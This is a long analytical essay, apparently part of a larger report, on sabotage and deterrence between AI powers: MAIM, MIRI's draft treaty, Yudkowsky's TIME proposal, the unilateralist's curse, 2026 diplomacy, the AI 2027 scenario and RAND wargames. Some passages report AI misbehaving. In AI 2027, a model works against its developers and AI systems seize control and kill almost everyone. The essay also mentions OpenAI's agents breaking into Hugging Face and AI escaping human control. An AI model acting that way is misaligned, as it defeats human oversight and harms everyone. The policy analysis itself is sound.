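This fear depends on how far ahead the rival gets. Wildeford and Delaney doubted in April 2025 that any country would pull far ahead, because China was then only about six months behind. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a small lead could grow suddenly through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build better AI.

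The next premise is that rivals will see this coming. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on foreign laboratories, and that military hackers prepare attacks on rivals' technology even when tensions are low. They also think sabotage is easier than defence. The most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of chips in large, hot buildings, most laboratories have weak security, and a powerful state could block the chip supply for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and slow the laboratory's research.

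If these premises hold, a state that bids for dominance should expect to lose its project, so it won't try. Wildeford and Delaney describe the intended result as a bargain in which the United States accepts limits on AI because it prefers them to a war with China, and China accepts limits too. But under the strategy, the United States should also stay competitive, and China may have trouble telling a competitive American program from a bid for dominance.

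### A prediction and a recommendation

Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM the default, meaning that states can already cripple each other's AI projects and will do so if frightened enough. They also advise governments to make this situation more stable. That advice could be bad even if the prediction about sabotage is right, because sabotage might be likely to cause a war. Delaney's estimate of about 25%, discussed earlier, concerns only the prediction.

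The advice is for states to agree on which AI projects are intolerable, make the escalation ladder clear in advance, build data centers in remote places, let rivals verify what the chips are doing, and avoid hardening data centers in ways that look like preparation for a bid for dominance. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford's article, conceded that the original paper could have separated prediction from advice more clearly. The commenter argued that AI projects happen to be vulnerable today because they need so many chips in one place, and that governments should preserve this vulnerability as the technology changes, for example by threatening to sabotage any large underground data center a rival tries to build.

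In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stay vulnerable to nuclear attack by limiting their missile defences. The limits lasted 30 years, but the defences would not have stopped a large attack even without them. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, attributes nuclear vulnerability far more to the physics of missile defence than to any American wish to remain vulnerable. He also doubts that Washington could easily make its AI industry vulnerable enough to reassure China.

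Whether the advice is good depends partly on values. Delaney compares three outcomes: a nuclear war provoked by sabotage, a negotiated slowdown, and an American superintelligence that nobody tries to stop. Suppose a slowdown would raise the chance of building superintelligence safely from 40% to 70%, and an American official considers a safe future shared with China 80% as good as a safe one dominated by America. If the American-dominated future is worth 1 and nuclear war is worth 0, the slowdown is worth 0.56 and racing is worth 0.40, so this official should prefer MAIM as long as its chance of causing a nuclear war is below about 29%. Someone who thinks safety research will succeed without extra time should accept much less risk, or none.

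According to Delaney, a supporter of MAIM might even oppose the strongest cybersecurity for AI laboratories, because weaker security would let rivals see what the laboratories are doing and attack them with hackers instead of missiles. But weaker security would also make theft easier.

### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name deliberately echoes "mutual assured destruction", the condition in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a formula for when a first strike would be worthwhile. Let π be the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I the cost of mounting the attack. A state strikes only if the prize is worth more than

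V = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

If I is 1 and D is 100, the prize has to be worth more than 102 when π is 50%, and more than 910 when π is 10%. Weapons that can survive a first strike therefore make attacking very unattractive. The paper finds no such protection in a race to AGI, because it assumes the loser can't hit back.

MAIM tries to solve this problem by having a rival disable the project before the dangerous AI exists. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear program. The comparison is less encouraging than they suggest, because years of sabotage and threats did not deter Iran from building a large enrichment program, and its enemies eventually bombed it twice.

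Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work and find them missing or doubtful in MAIM. The replies in the table come mostly from Hendrycks and Khoja.

| Nuclear deterrence | Problem for MAIM | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| A launch is an unmistakable trigger | AI improves gradually | Fully automated AI research can be the trigger, and vague threats also deter |
| Governments can see missiles coming | Rivals may miss a project or misjudge it | A recursion would probably take months or years |
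| The victim knows who attacked | Saboteurs can hide | Likely failure deters a project, whoever causes it |
| Enough weapons survive to retaliate | An AI attack might prevent any response | MAIM does not depend on retaliation |
| Retaliation almost always succeeds | Laboratories can rebuild or move | Most chips sit in a few large, vulnerable sites |
| Warheads do not launch themselves | AI may escape human control | This gives other states another reason to intervene |
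| Both sides understand the danger | Few governments think this way yet | Nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930 |

The reply about retaliation is good because a state that acts first doesn't need forces that can survive a first strike. The analogy with nuclear deterrence therefore fails, but its failure doesn't undermine MAIM.

The reply about attribution is only partly right. Anonymous sabotage can ruin a training run, but Hendrycks and Khoja also want early, mild attacks to serve as a warning to a rival that it has crossed a line. An anonymous attack can't do that. If the rival's engineers blame a software bug, they will fix it and carry on.

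### Would rivals see a bid in time?

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits, that rivals would monitor the wrong things. Chips, computing power and data centers are relatively easy to track, but progress may come from new algorithms, new model designs or more efficient use of data. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, surprised senior American officials, partly because it had needed much less hardware than they expected.

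Misjudging a rival's progress would be dangerous in either direction. Arnold imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that it is racing ahead. The United States then sabotages a harmless project, and China retaliates. He also imagines American spies missing an important new model design, which lets China get superintelligence unopposed. China would have many places to watch, because the United States has at least a dozen laboratories working on leading models. Spying also causes trouble because an agent who can check a laboratory's progress can often steal its methods.

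Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is true, but it doesn't help their case much, because a government that adopts MAIM has to decide when to attack and so needs better information than one that only wants to protect itself. Their better answer is that states could reduce the problem by agreeing to inspections and by tracking where chips are.

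Getting those inspections is itself a problem. David Abecassis of MIRI finds the reasoning circular, because a state would use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections but would need inspections to know when the threat should apply. The reasoning isn't entirely circular, since spies could provide enough evidence to start the process, but a state would have to make its first threats when its information was worst.

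Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think ordinary arms control is a poor fit for AI because military and civilian uses are so closely mixed that inspectors would have to see both military and economic secrets. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for instance by running it on separate hardware. Separate hardware might calm fears about weapons, but it would do less about superintelligence, which a laboratory with no military customers could build.

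Even good information may arrive too late. Suppose a government needs two months to notice that a rival has fully automated its research, one month to decide what to do and two months to prepare an attack. It can act in time if the rival takes a year to get from automated research to superintelligence, but not if that takes three weeks, as Abecassis thinks possible. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections range from months to years. The government could still have less time than that, because a project may produce AI that can defend it long before it produces superintelligence.

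The five months may also have no clear starting point. If a laboratory automates another 5% of its research every month, all of its research will be automated in 20 months without any single step that looks like grounds for war. Developers can make a finished model much more capable with better tools and further training, so inspecting it once would not be enough.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that threats can deter without exact thresholds. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how devastating it would have to be, and no rival has shut down the American power grid. Mueller adds that a precise red line lets an opponent know how far it can safely go. These are good arguments about threats against rare and extreme acts, but they apply less well to AI research, which laboratories do every day and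 governments want to continue up to some point.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the advanced chip plants or the huge concentrations of chips that leading models require. Rivals could monitor those more easily. But his version would hold back advanced AI altogether and postpone its benefits, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues hope to let safer development continue.

### When sabotage only delays a project

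In the compute-denial model described earlier, even large strikes would delay a rival's program by only one to five years. Abecassis doubts that a state seeking permanent security, or fearing permanent defeat, would give up because of a delay. Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation made a related objection in March 2025. They argued that a state loses its program whether it halts to avoid sabotage or continues and is sabotaged, so it may as well continue.

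Suppose superintelligence would be worth 100 to a state, the attempt costs 10, and sabotage defeats it with probability m. The attempt is then worth

100 × (1 − m) − 10

so the threat works only if m is above 90%. Sabotage that merely delays the project defeats it only if the rival uses the time to catch up, which makes 90% very hard to reach.

The saboteur could also threaten punishment beyond the project, such as strikes on military bases. If the state loses another 100 from this punishment whenever the attempt fails, m only has to be above 45%. This is why Abecassis expects MAIM to drift from sabotaging AI projects toward threatening whole countries, which would make it more effective and far more dangerous.

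Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack, such as fully automated research. They also present MAIM as a way to get through the dangerous years until states can verify each other's restraint. A delay of two or three years is valuable if governments use it to make that verification possible. Abecassis concedes that cautious leaders might give up a project that was likely to fail, even if the possible prize justified the gamble in theory. The objection remains strong against the original claim that no state would dare to try.

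Fear of the technology could also restrain a state without threats from its rivals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reports signs that states increasingly see losing control of superintelligence as harmful, which makes a joint pause more likely to be in their interest. Governments that already wanted to stop would rely less on sabotage and more on inspections.

### Threatening a nuclear power

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also think the threat is hard to believe, because of the many targets and poor intelligence discussed earlier. They add that a state that reaches superintelligence before the attack could prevent it. Both governments would therefore want to strike early, a situation Rehman and colleagues call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

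Wildeford and Delaney point out that the victim can make threats too. The United States could promise massive retaliation for any attack on its AI industry, harden its data centers and hide its progress. They consider this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines. China would then have to choose between risking American domination and risking nuclear war, and it might prefer the first.

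Hendrycks and Khoja don't really answer this objection. They argue that a state can show its resolve by starting with mild sabotage and escalating gradually, which is plausible for cyberattacks. But their power grid example supports the critics. If fear of nuclear retaliation keeps rivals from attacking American electricity supplies, it should also keep them from attacking American data centers.

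The most believable threats are therefore the ones that would delay a rival least. A state can credibly threaten to interfere with a rival's training runs, since states already hack each other, but this would probably delay the rival by weeks or a few months. A delay of a year or more would require missile strikes, and the rival may well think a threat to launch them is a bluff.

### A reason to hide

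Arnold expects states under MAIM to adopt extreme secrecy and perhaps to spread false information that makes their progress look slower. A government that thinks a rival will sabotage its best project has a strong reason to hide which one it is.

Hendrycks and Khoja think states would prefer mutual visibility to an all-out race. They say that if a rival hardened its projects and refused transparency and negotiation despite repeated warnings, other states would have "ample confirmation" of its hostile intentions. Refusing every offer to talk would be worrying, but rivals could not infer much from secrecy alone. Suppose 20% of a country's large AI projects are dangerous, and it hides 90% of the dangerous ones and 30% of the harmless ones. A hidden project then has a 43% chance of being dangerous. If fear of sabotage leads the country to hide 80% of its harmless projects instead of 30%, that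 chance falls to 22%, barely above the 20% for all its large projects.

The threat of sabotage can deprive a saboteur of some of the evidence it needs. Inspections could restore that evidence, but only if a country that expects attacks lets inspectors in.

### Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium

In early 2026, Mazarr proposed an alternative in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He calls MAIM compelling and useful for debate, but thinks it is designed for the wrong future. He expects superintelligence to arrive through thousands of small steps, with some fields advancing much faster than others. Biology and strategic decision-making may be too complicated for intelligence alone to bring quick gains, and factories would still need years to turn discoveries into products. On this view, there would be no single moment when one state could gain complete dominance, and so none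 that would justify an attack.

He worries more about a series of separate dangers, such as terrorists designing a pathogen, criminals attacking infrastructure, or an AI model causing harm by itself. He thought the first serious cases might come within months. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that summer fits the last danger fairly well, and bombing a Chinese data center would not have helped prevent it.

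His strategy, Resilient Equilibrium, has four elements. The first is restraint and reassurance. The United States would make the mutual promise not to attack AI programs part of its official doctrine, and it would avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggested it meant to subjugate others. The two countries could also cooperate against shared dangers, such as AI-designed biological weapons. Mazarr admits that the countries trust each other too little for promises alone to work.

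The second element is better intelligence on AI programs in China and elsewhere, including the ability to detect signs of misuse or lost control and to identify attackers. Mazarr expects this to become more important than intelligence on foreign armies. All the difficulties with observation that Arnold describes apply here, but a mistake would usually do less harm because Washington would not be using the information to decide whether to attack.

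Third, the United States would keep investing in AI and its adoption, so that it never fell far enough behind to become desperate. The fourth and most important element is resilience. This includes the dispersed and hardened data centers discussed earlier and, across the rest of society, much stronger cybersecurity, protected infrastructure, public training, disaster recovery, and practice in running essential services when systems fail. It also includes work on keeping AI under human control.

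Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic that kept the Cold War peaceful, because it relies on first strikes instead of making them pointless. He wants a country to be able to absorb an attack on its AI industry and retaliate by other means. Frelinger and Mueller's "AGI Rideout" strategy also relies on resilience.

This seems less likely than MAIM to start a war, and a government could adopt much of it without waiting for China. The September 2026 agreements on a regular AI dialogue and an incident channel are closer to Mazarr's reassurance than to mutual threats. When he wrote, he saw little sign that either government was thinking in MAIM's terms. American officials assumed they could stay ahead, and most Chinese experts expected a gradual contest in which using AI widely mattered as much as having the best model.

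The argument's weak point is its assumption that progress will stay gradual enough. The sudden jump in the hacking tests described earlier fits Mazarr's picture of uneven progress, but hacking matters a great deal in a conflict. A rival might also see American investment and hardened data centers together as the bid for dominance that Hendrycks and colleagues warn about.

Mazarr relies on resilience to absorb such shocks. That is a reasonable response to a cyberattack or an economic setback, and possibly to a rival with better weapons. It is much weaker against a foreign laboratory that is about to lose control of a superintelligence, because his strategy gives other states no way to make the laboratory stop.

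## Should one state or a coalition stop a dangerous AI project?

A laboratory about to lose control of a superintelligence would endanger every country, so many governments might want to stop it. One could act alone, as Israel did at Osirak, or several could agree on limits and enforce them together.

### Acting alone or together

Coalitions are slow. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the American-led coalition took more than five months to begin its air campaign, partly because it had to move troops and win support. An AI project might go from automated research to superintelligence in less time. Coalitions also leak plans. In 1998 a French officer at NATO headquarters passed plans for air strikes on Yugoslavia to a Serbian contact. Advance warning of a strike on a data center would let the owner copy the model weights elsewhere.

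A coalition's advantage over a single state comes after the attack, when it could keep the project from rebuilding. A strike only delays a program that can buy more chips, and chips, memory and chipmaking machines come largely from the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. A coalition that included those countries could block the sales. Otherwise, the attacker might have to bomb again, as the United States and Israel did in Iran. Coalitions can weaken over time, though. UN inspectors dismantled much of Iraq's weapons industry after 1991, but by the end of 1998 the Security Council was divided and the inspectors had left.

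A group also has a better claim to be acting for everyone. The Security Council can authorise force that would be illegal for one state to use on its own. China would probably see an American strike on its data centers as an attempt to protect the American lead, even if Washington's motive was safety. That view would be harder to defend if countries with no lead to protect had joined in.

### The unilateralist's curse

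A group of well-meaning states may still attack too often if each can act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain that the decision then depends on the state that most favors an attack, which is also the state most likely to have overestimated its value.

Suppose five states could each disable a harmless foreign data center, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a strike justified. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one attacks. With ten states, that chance rises to 65%. If the five states attack only when a majority votes to, at least three have to be wrong, and the chance of a mistaken attack falls below 1%.

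Requiring unanimity creates the opposite problem. If a strike is justified and each of the five has a 10% chance of wrongly opposing it, there is a 41% chance that at least one blocks it. Bostrom and colleagues cite UN Security Council vetoes as an example. A majority vote keeps both kinds of error rare.

These figures assume that the states make their mistakes independently. If all five rely on the same false intelligence report, a vote doesn't help. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, even some governments that opposed the war believed Iraq had banned weapons.

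A government with secret evidence may be unable to hold a vote, but it can still allow for the unilateralist's curse by asking what an attack would be worth if every other capable state had considered it and decided against it. In one of the paper's examples, the apparent benefit each member should require before acting is nearly twice as large in a group of four as in a group of two.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could cause an enormous explosion. At first he told nobody, but when war broke out he told colleagues because he feared a German bomb. Bostrom and colleagues credit him with starting Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project after deciding he had overestimated the German threat.

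Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support more conformity, since dissidents and whistleblowers have often done good by acting alone. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites this concession to argue against them. But leaking a document is very different from bombing a nuclear power. The curse is also less serious where something else already deters states from acting. Fear of retaliation deters missile strikes much more than deniable cyberattacks, so mistaken attacks by a single state are most likely to be covert.

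### Yudkowsky's article in TIME

In March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had earlier developed the idea of pivotal acts, called on governments to act together to stop advanced AI. His article in TIME, *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, proposed an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. Countries would shut down the largest clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold, and keep lowering the limit on computing power as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

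Yudkowsky also wrote that preventing extinction by AI should take priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of one to stop large training runs. Vice's headline, *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, reflects how this sounded to many people but overstates his position, because accepting some risk of a war is not the same as preferring one. He later clarified that he was not proposing nuclear strikes on data centers. He also did not ask individuals or companies to attack anyone, or the United States to act alone. He wanted China to see that Washington was not seeking an advantage.

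Whether a strike is worth the risk of war depends on how dangerous the training run is. Suppose a strike has a 2% chance of starting a nuclear war that kills half of humanity, and a 25% chance of preventing extinction if the project would otherwise cause it. The expected loss from war is 1% of all people, so the strike saves lives on average only if the project's chance of causing extinction is above 4%. One reader of the article similarly wrote that most people would find the plan deranged if the risk were about 1% and would support drastic measures if it were above 50%. Other readers objected that during a ban lasting decades, many people would die whom advanced AI might have saved through better medicine.

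Critics also questioned the plan's legality. A commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* knew of no treaty that allowed its members to use force against a non-member that had not attacked first. Yudkowsky accepted that such a threat would be extraordinary and cited Israel's strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor as a precedent, but the commenter replied that the strike had been unlawful. The objection is sound because, under Article 103 of the UN Charter, countries' Charter duties override their other treaties, so a group of states can't use a treaty to give itself a right to bomb outsiders. It would need the Security Council's approval or a convincing claim of self-defence.

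In a later essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky describes the force behind such a law as "meant to be predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". Unlike a surprise attack, a published limit gives a government the chance to comply. But a country that never accepted the limit may see little difference between its enforcement and a surprise attack.

### MIRI's draft treaty

An early draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a worldwide moratorium, borrowing from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Two years later, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, published a much more detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The two countries would form its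 Executive Council, at least at first, and both would have to agree to nearly every important decision.

The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the limit considered earlier for an ultimatum. Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a monitored building. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would take about two years to reach the training limit, so an unmonitored owner could not easily break it. The treaty would also restrict research into more efficient algorithms.

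A government that suspected a violation would first ask for an explanation. The accused country would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. The council could then arrange an inspection, require the country to give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls "Protective Actions". These include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips, and military strikes on AI hardware.

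Any member with credible evidence of a project aimed at superintelligence could take such action against any country, inside or outside the treaty. The action would have to be necessary, proportionate and, except in emergencies, a last resort. The attacker would have to announce what it was targeting and what would make it stop, and it could not use the attack to seize territory or change a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate against an attack that met these conditions, but a country whose data centers had been destroyed would probably deny that the attack met them.

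The treaty leaves the unilateralist's curse in place, because one member can attack without a vote and the council would review the attack only afterwards. Shared inspection data would make mistaken attacks less likely. If it cut each state's chance of error from 10% to 2%, the chance of a mistaken attack by at least one of five states would fall from 41% to about 10%. Requiring approval before an attack would reduce that chance further but might take too long. Scher and colleagues accept that no agreement can stop a country from doing what it thinks its security requires.

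The draft treaty's withdrawal rules are meant to keep a country from escaping its limits by leaving. A country would have to give a year's notice and use that year to hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its chipmaking equipment. It could still face attack after it left. North Korea's case shows how hard it is to stop a country that leaves a treaty, because sanctions did not make it give up its bombs after it left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips.

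Progress since 2025 has made the plan harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues focused on stopping new training because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to do much AI research. They warned that more capable models would require more intrusive controls on how people use them. Models now do a growing share of the leading laboratories' research, so inspectors would have to monitor how existing chips are used as well as prevent large training runs.

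### Holding AI back without a treaty

Countries might restrain each other's AI projects without an agreement. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) calls this a "Threat of Sabotage" regime and treats MAIM as one version of it. The debate over MAIM showed that such a regime works only if rivals notice a forbidden project in time to stop it.

Countries could give rivals a better chance of stopping a dangerous project in time by letting them see more of its progress, or by dismantling data centers so that a forbidden project took longer. They might also ban data centers in bunkers or on submarines. Barnett and Scher point out that repeated sabotage may stop working as each side uses up its methods and the other repairs its weaknesses. Laboratories would also need security strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let rival governments in, which would be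 difficult.

Barnett and Scher rate this regime's risks against three alternatives. "Lock-in" here means a lasting harmful order, such as a worldwide dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American government project to dominate AI | High | Low | High | High |
| Private development with light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
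| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are judgements by researchers who favour a halt. Their rating of the risk of war under a halt as low looks optimistic, since the treaty that Scher helped draft six months later relies on the threat of military strikes. A more persuasive argument for a halt is that threats of sabotage address rivalry but do little about carelessness. Even if the United States and China trusted each other not to seek dominance, both might still rush to build superintelligence for economic reasons and lose control of it.

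### A part for middle powers

Most countries could not stop an American or Chinese project by force, and MIRI's draft gives them no vote unless the two founders admit them to the council. Bostrom and colleagues mention the objection that if only those able to act can vote, everyone else may have to live with the result. Excluding states that lack the means to attack also favours those most willing to use force, because some states chose not to acquire those means.

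Supporters of "multi-sovereign deterrence" would extend MAIM to many countries. An international organisation would hold most of the world's advanced chips in a few secure sites and develop AI there. The organisation and each member state could monitor the work and halt it. Britain, France and other European countries could start the coalition and announce which kinds of AI project they would act against, hoping to persuade the larger powers to join.

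If any of 20 members could order a halt alone, and each had an independent 10% chance of doing so wrongly, there would be an 88% chance of at least one mistaken order. Requiring six votes would reduce the chance of a mistaken halt to about 1%. Switching off computers by mistake is also much less harmful than bombing them, because someone can switch them on again. A bigger weakness is that whichever country hosted the chips could seize them.

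European threats to sabotage an American or Chinese project would not be very credible. Britain and France have nuclear weapons, but Britain relies on the United States for the missiles that carry its warheads. Middle powers have more leverage through supply chains. The Netherlands could stop ASML from shipping its lithography machines, and South Korea could withhold memory chips. These threats are also limited, because ASML's most advanced machines use a light source made in California.

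### If the leader is the dangerous project

A coalition has the most trouble holding its strongest member to the rules. The United States has most of the world's AI compute, so an agreement that exempted it would leave most AI chips unmonitored.

Under MIRI's draft, a surprise inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, so Washington could block an inspection of an American laboratory and Beijing could block one of a Chinese laboratory. Scher and colleagues say they modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its much larger council votes within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the vote. The convention's rule would be better for AI, though no country has ever requested a surprise inspection under it, so nobody knows whether a great power would let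 the inspectors in.

The United States and China could also agree to exempt themselves. The draft lets the coalition's technical staff approve training runs above the limit for purposes they consider safe, unless either country objects. Other members might suspect the two of sharing a monopoly. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar weakness, since it lets five countries keep nuclear weapons while the other members promise not to acquire them. India called this discriminatory, never joined, and built its own bomb.

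If Washington blocked an inspection, China could still rely on its own spies and the data the coalition had already collected. China could then take Protective Actions, but that would mean attacking a nuclear power, and the threat would be no more credible than it is under MAIM. A treaty would at least give other countries an agreed definition of a violation. It would also help insiders report violations, because members would have to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

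The American government can stop a dangerous American laboratory more easily than any other government, because it can use courts and police instead of missiles. This works against a reckless company, but not if the government runs the project itself or believes it has to win the race.

### Diplomacy in late 2026

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that enforcement of any AI agreement would have to be very strong, perhaps responding even to small violations. They found few concrete enforcement proposals and suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point, which governments have not yet adopted for this purpose.

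On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. A week later, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" under which humans would always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office says it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain plans to pursue the compact during its G20 presidency in 2027.

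A smaller group had already signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Next Web reports that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and neither the United States nor China signed. Those two countries have their own incident channel. After meeting Xi in November, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

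None of these initiatives, as announced, provides for sanctions or force against a country that builds a dangerous AI. They are closest to the first stage of Scher and colleagues' plan, which starts with transparency and trust-building measures and adds binding limits later. The Manchester Compact has the advantage that both the United States and China belong to the G20. But the G20 works by consensus, so either country could block any enforcement clause that Britain proposed.

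## What do scenarios and wargames show about sabotage between AI powers?

No government has publicly admitted sabotaging a rival's AI program to protect its own lead, so researchers have no real case to study and use invented ones instead. They either write scenarios, in which the writer chooses every move, or run wargames, in which players decide for governments and companies. CNAS recommends one such wargame on stopping China from developing AGI.

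Games are good at revealing what planners have missed. Thomas Schelling, who ran crisis games for the US government, observed that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them, but an opposing team can. Games also show what information players would want in a crisis and where they would misread each other. In September 1964, a Pentagon game called Sigma II suggested that bombing would not make North Vietnam give up, which proved correct after the United States began a long bombing campaign six months later.

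Games can't show how likely a real attack is. If players attacked in three of six runs, the true rate for that game could be anywhere from about 12% to 88%. Even a thousand runs would only show how such players behave when no lives are at stake.

### Theft and sabotage in *AI 2027*

The best-known scenario is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and a fictional Chinese one, DeepCent, race to build superintelligence. It has two endings, and the table covers the one in which the race continues.

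| Date in the story | American lead | Hostile acts and plans |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | About six months | China plans to steal OpenBrain's model weights, and some officials discuss blockading or invading Taiwan |
| February 2027 | Almost none in models, once China has the weights | China steals OpenBrain's newest model, and the United States retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent |
| August 2027 | Two months | The White House asks the Pentagon for a plan to strike Chinese data centers, and Chinese hawks urge action against Taiwan |
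| November 2027 | Three months | China offers large concessions for a pause, and Washington refuses |

China has to decide when to steal OpenBrain's model weights. Its hackers think they can take a full set only once, because OpenBrain will then tighten its security. Stealing early would get them a weaker model, but if they wait, they may never get in.

The American cyberattacks do little serious damage because by then China has moved 40% of its AI compute to one heavily protected site and cut it off from outside networks. The site is one of the less accurate parts of the scenario so far. In the scenario, it has enough power by mid-2026 for the largest computing cluster in the world, but the real Horinger complex is nowhere near that size. The scenario's figure for China's share of the world's AI compute is much more accurate, at 12% compared with Epoch AI's recent estimate of about 10%.

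In the story, officials consider bombing a rival that is only two months behind, at a point when even a short lead represents a lot of research. In early 2026, AI makes OpenBrain's algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast as they otherwise would, so a six-month lead at that rate equals about nine months of ordinary progress. The multiplier rises to ten by June 2027 and 25 by August, so a two-month lead then equals somewhere between 20 and 50 months of ordinary progress.

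Neither country launches the strikes. In September 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their best model is working against them. Pausing would give up the lead unless the government sabotaged DeepCent, probably with missiles, or negotiated a treaty at the last minute. Both options seem extreme, so in October a committee of company and government representatives, afraid of losing the lead, votes 6–4 to keep using the model despite the warning signs. AI systems eventually take control in both countries and kill almost everyone.

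One of *AI 2027*'s less obvious choices is that China holds back after Washington refuses a pause, even though China's leader believes that American AI could soon overthrow the government. Delaney thinks a frightened China would more likely than not attack. Alexander himself has suggested, in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, that China might consider striking American data centers if it were three months behind, or that the danger might produce a deal. The same premises could therefore have led to a war in 2027.

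In July 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, pushed back its median forecast for AI that can do all of a company's coding by a year and a half. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, shortened its forecasts sharply. Everyone who wrote the update now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow down.

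The length of the stage between AI that takes over coding and superintelligence matters more for sabotage than the date the stage begins. In the story, it lasts nine months. The authors thought progress through 2027 could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower. At a fifth of the speed, the stage would last almost four years, long enough for an attack on chip plants to have a large effect in the compute-denial model. At five times the speed, it would last less than two months, and a government might still be debating the evidence when it ended.

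### RAND's Day After AGI exercises

Rich Girven of RAND reported in 2025 that its team had put officials and analysts through nine invented AI crises a total of 52 times in a year. The players spent a combined total of more than 1,400 hours on them. Girven says the goal is to prepare for crises, not to predict them.

Each exercise takes two hours and involves 10 to 16 people. In the runs RAND has described in most detail, the participants play the president's senior national security advisers. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and they discuss what to recommend. Then the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they discuss it again. Note-takers record the questions the advice depended on and the capabilities and plans the players wished they had.

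RAND ran the Two Moonshots scenario six times. Players first learn from American intelligence that China's leaders have approved a $200 billion program to build AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has already reached what it regards as AGI and asks for government support. The Chinese budget may sound less alarming now than in 2025, since Amazon alone plans to invest more than that in 2026.

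The players' advice depended on what they thought AGI would do. Those who expected it to give the first country to get it a major advantage gave more aggressive advice. According to Predd and colleagues, these players seriously considered options that could destabilise relations with China, and carrying out their advice would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Players who worried most about AI's dangers to humanity would have given up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. The players could not settle the disagreement during the game because they had no way to check the Chinese timetable or the American company's claim. They wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether an AGI announcement was true and whether the advantage would last.

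A real president would face the same uncertainty. Advisers might appear to be arguing about China when their unstated disagreement was about AGI. Testing the company's model would reduce some of the uncertainty, but it would reveal little about how long China would need to catch up.

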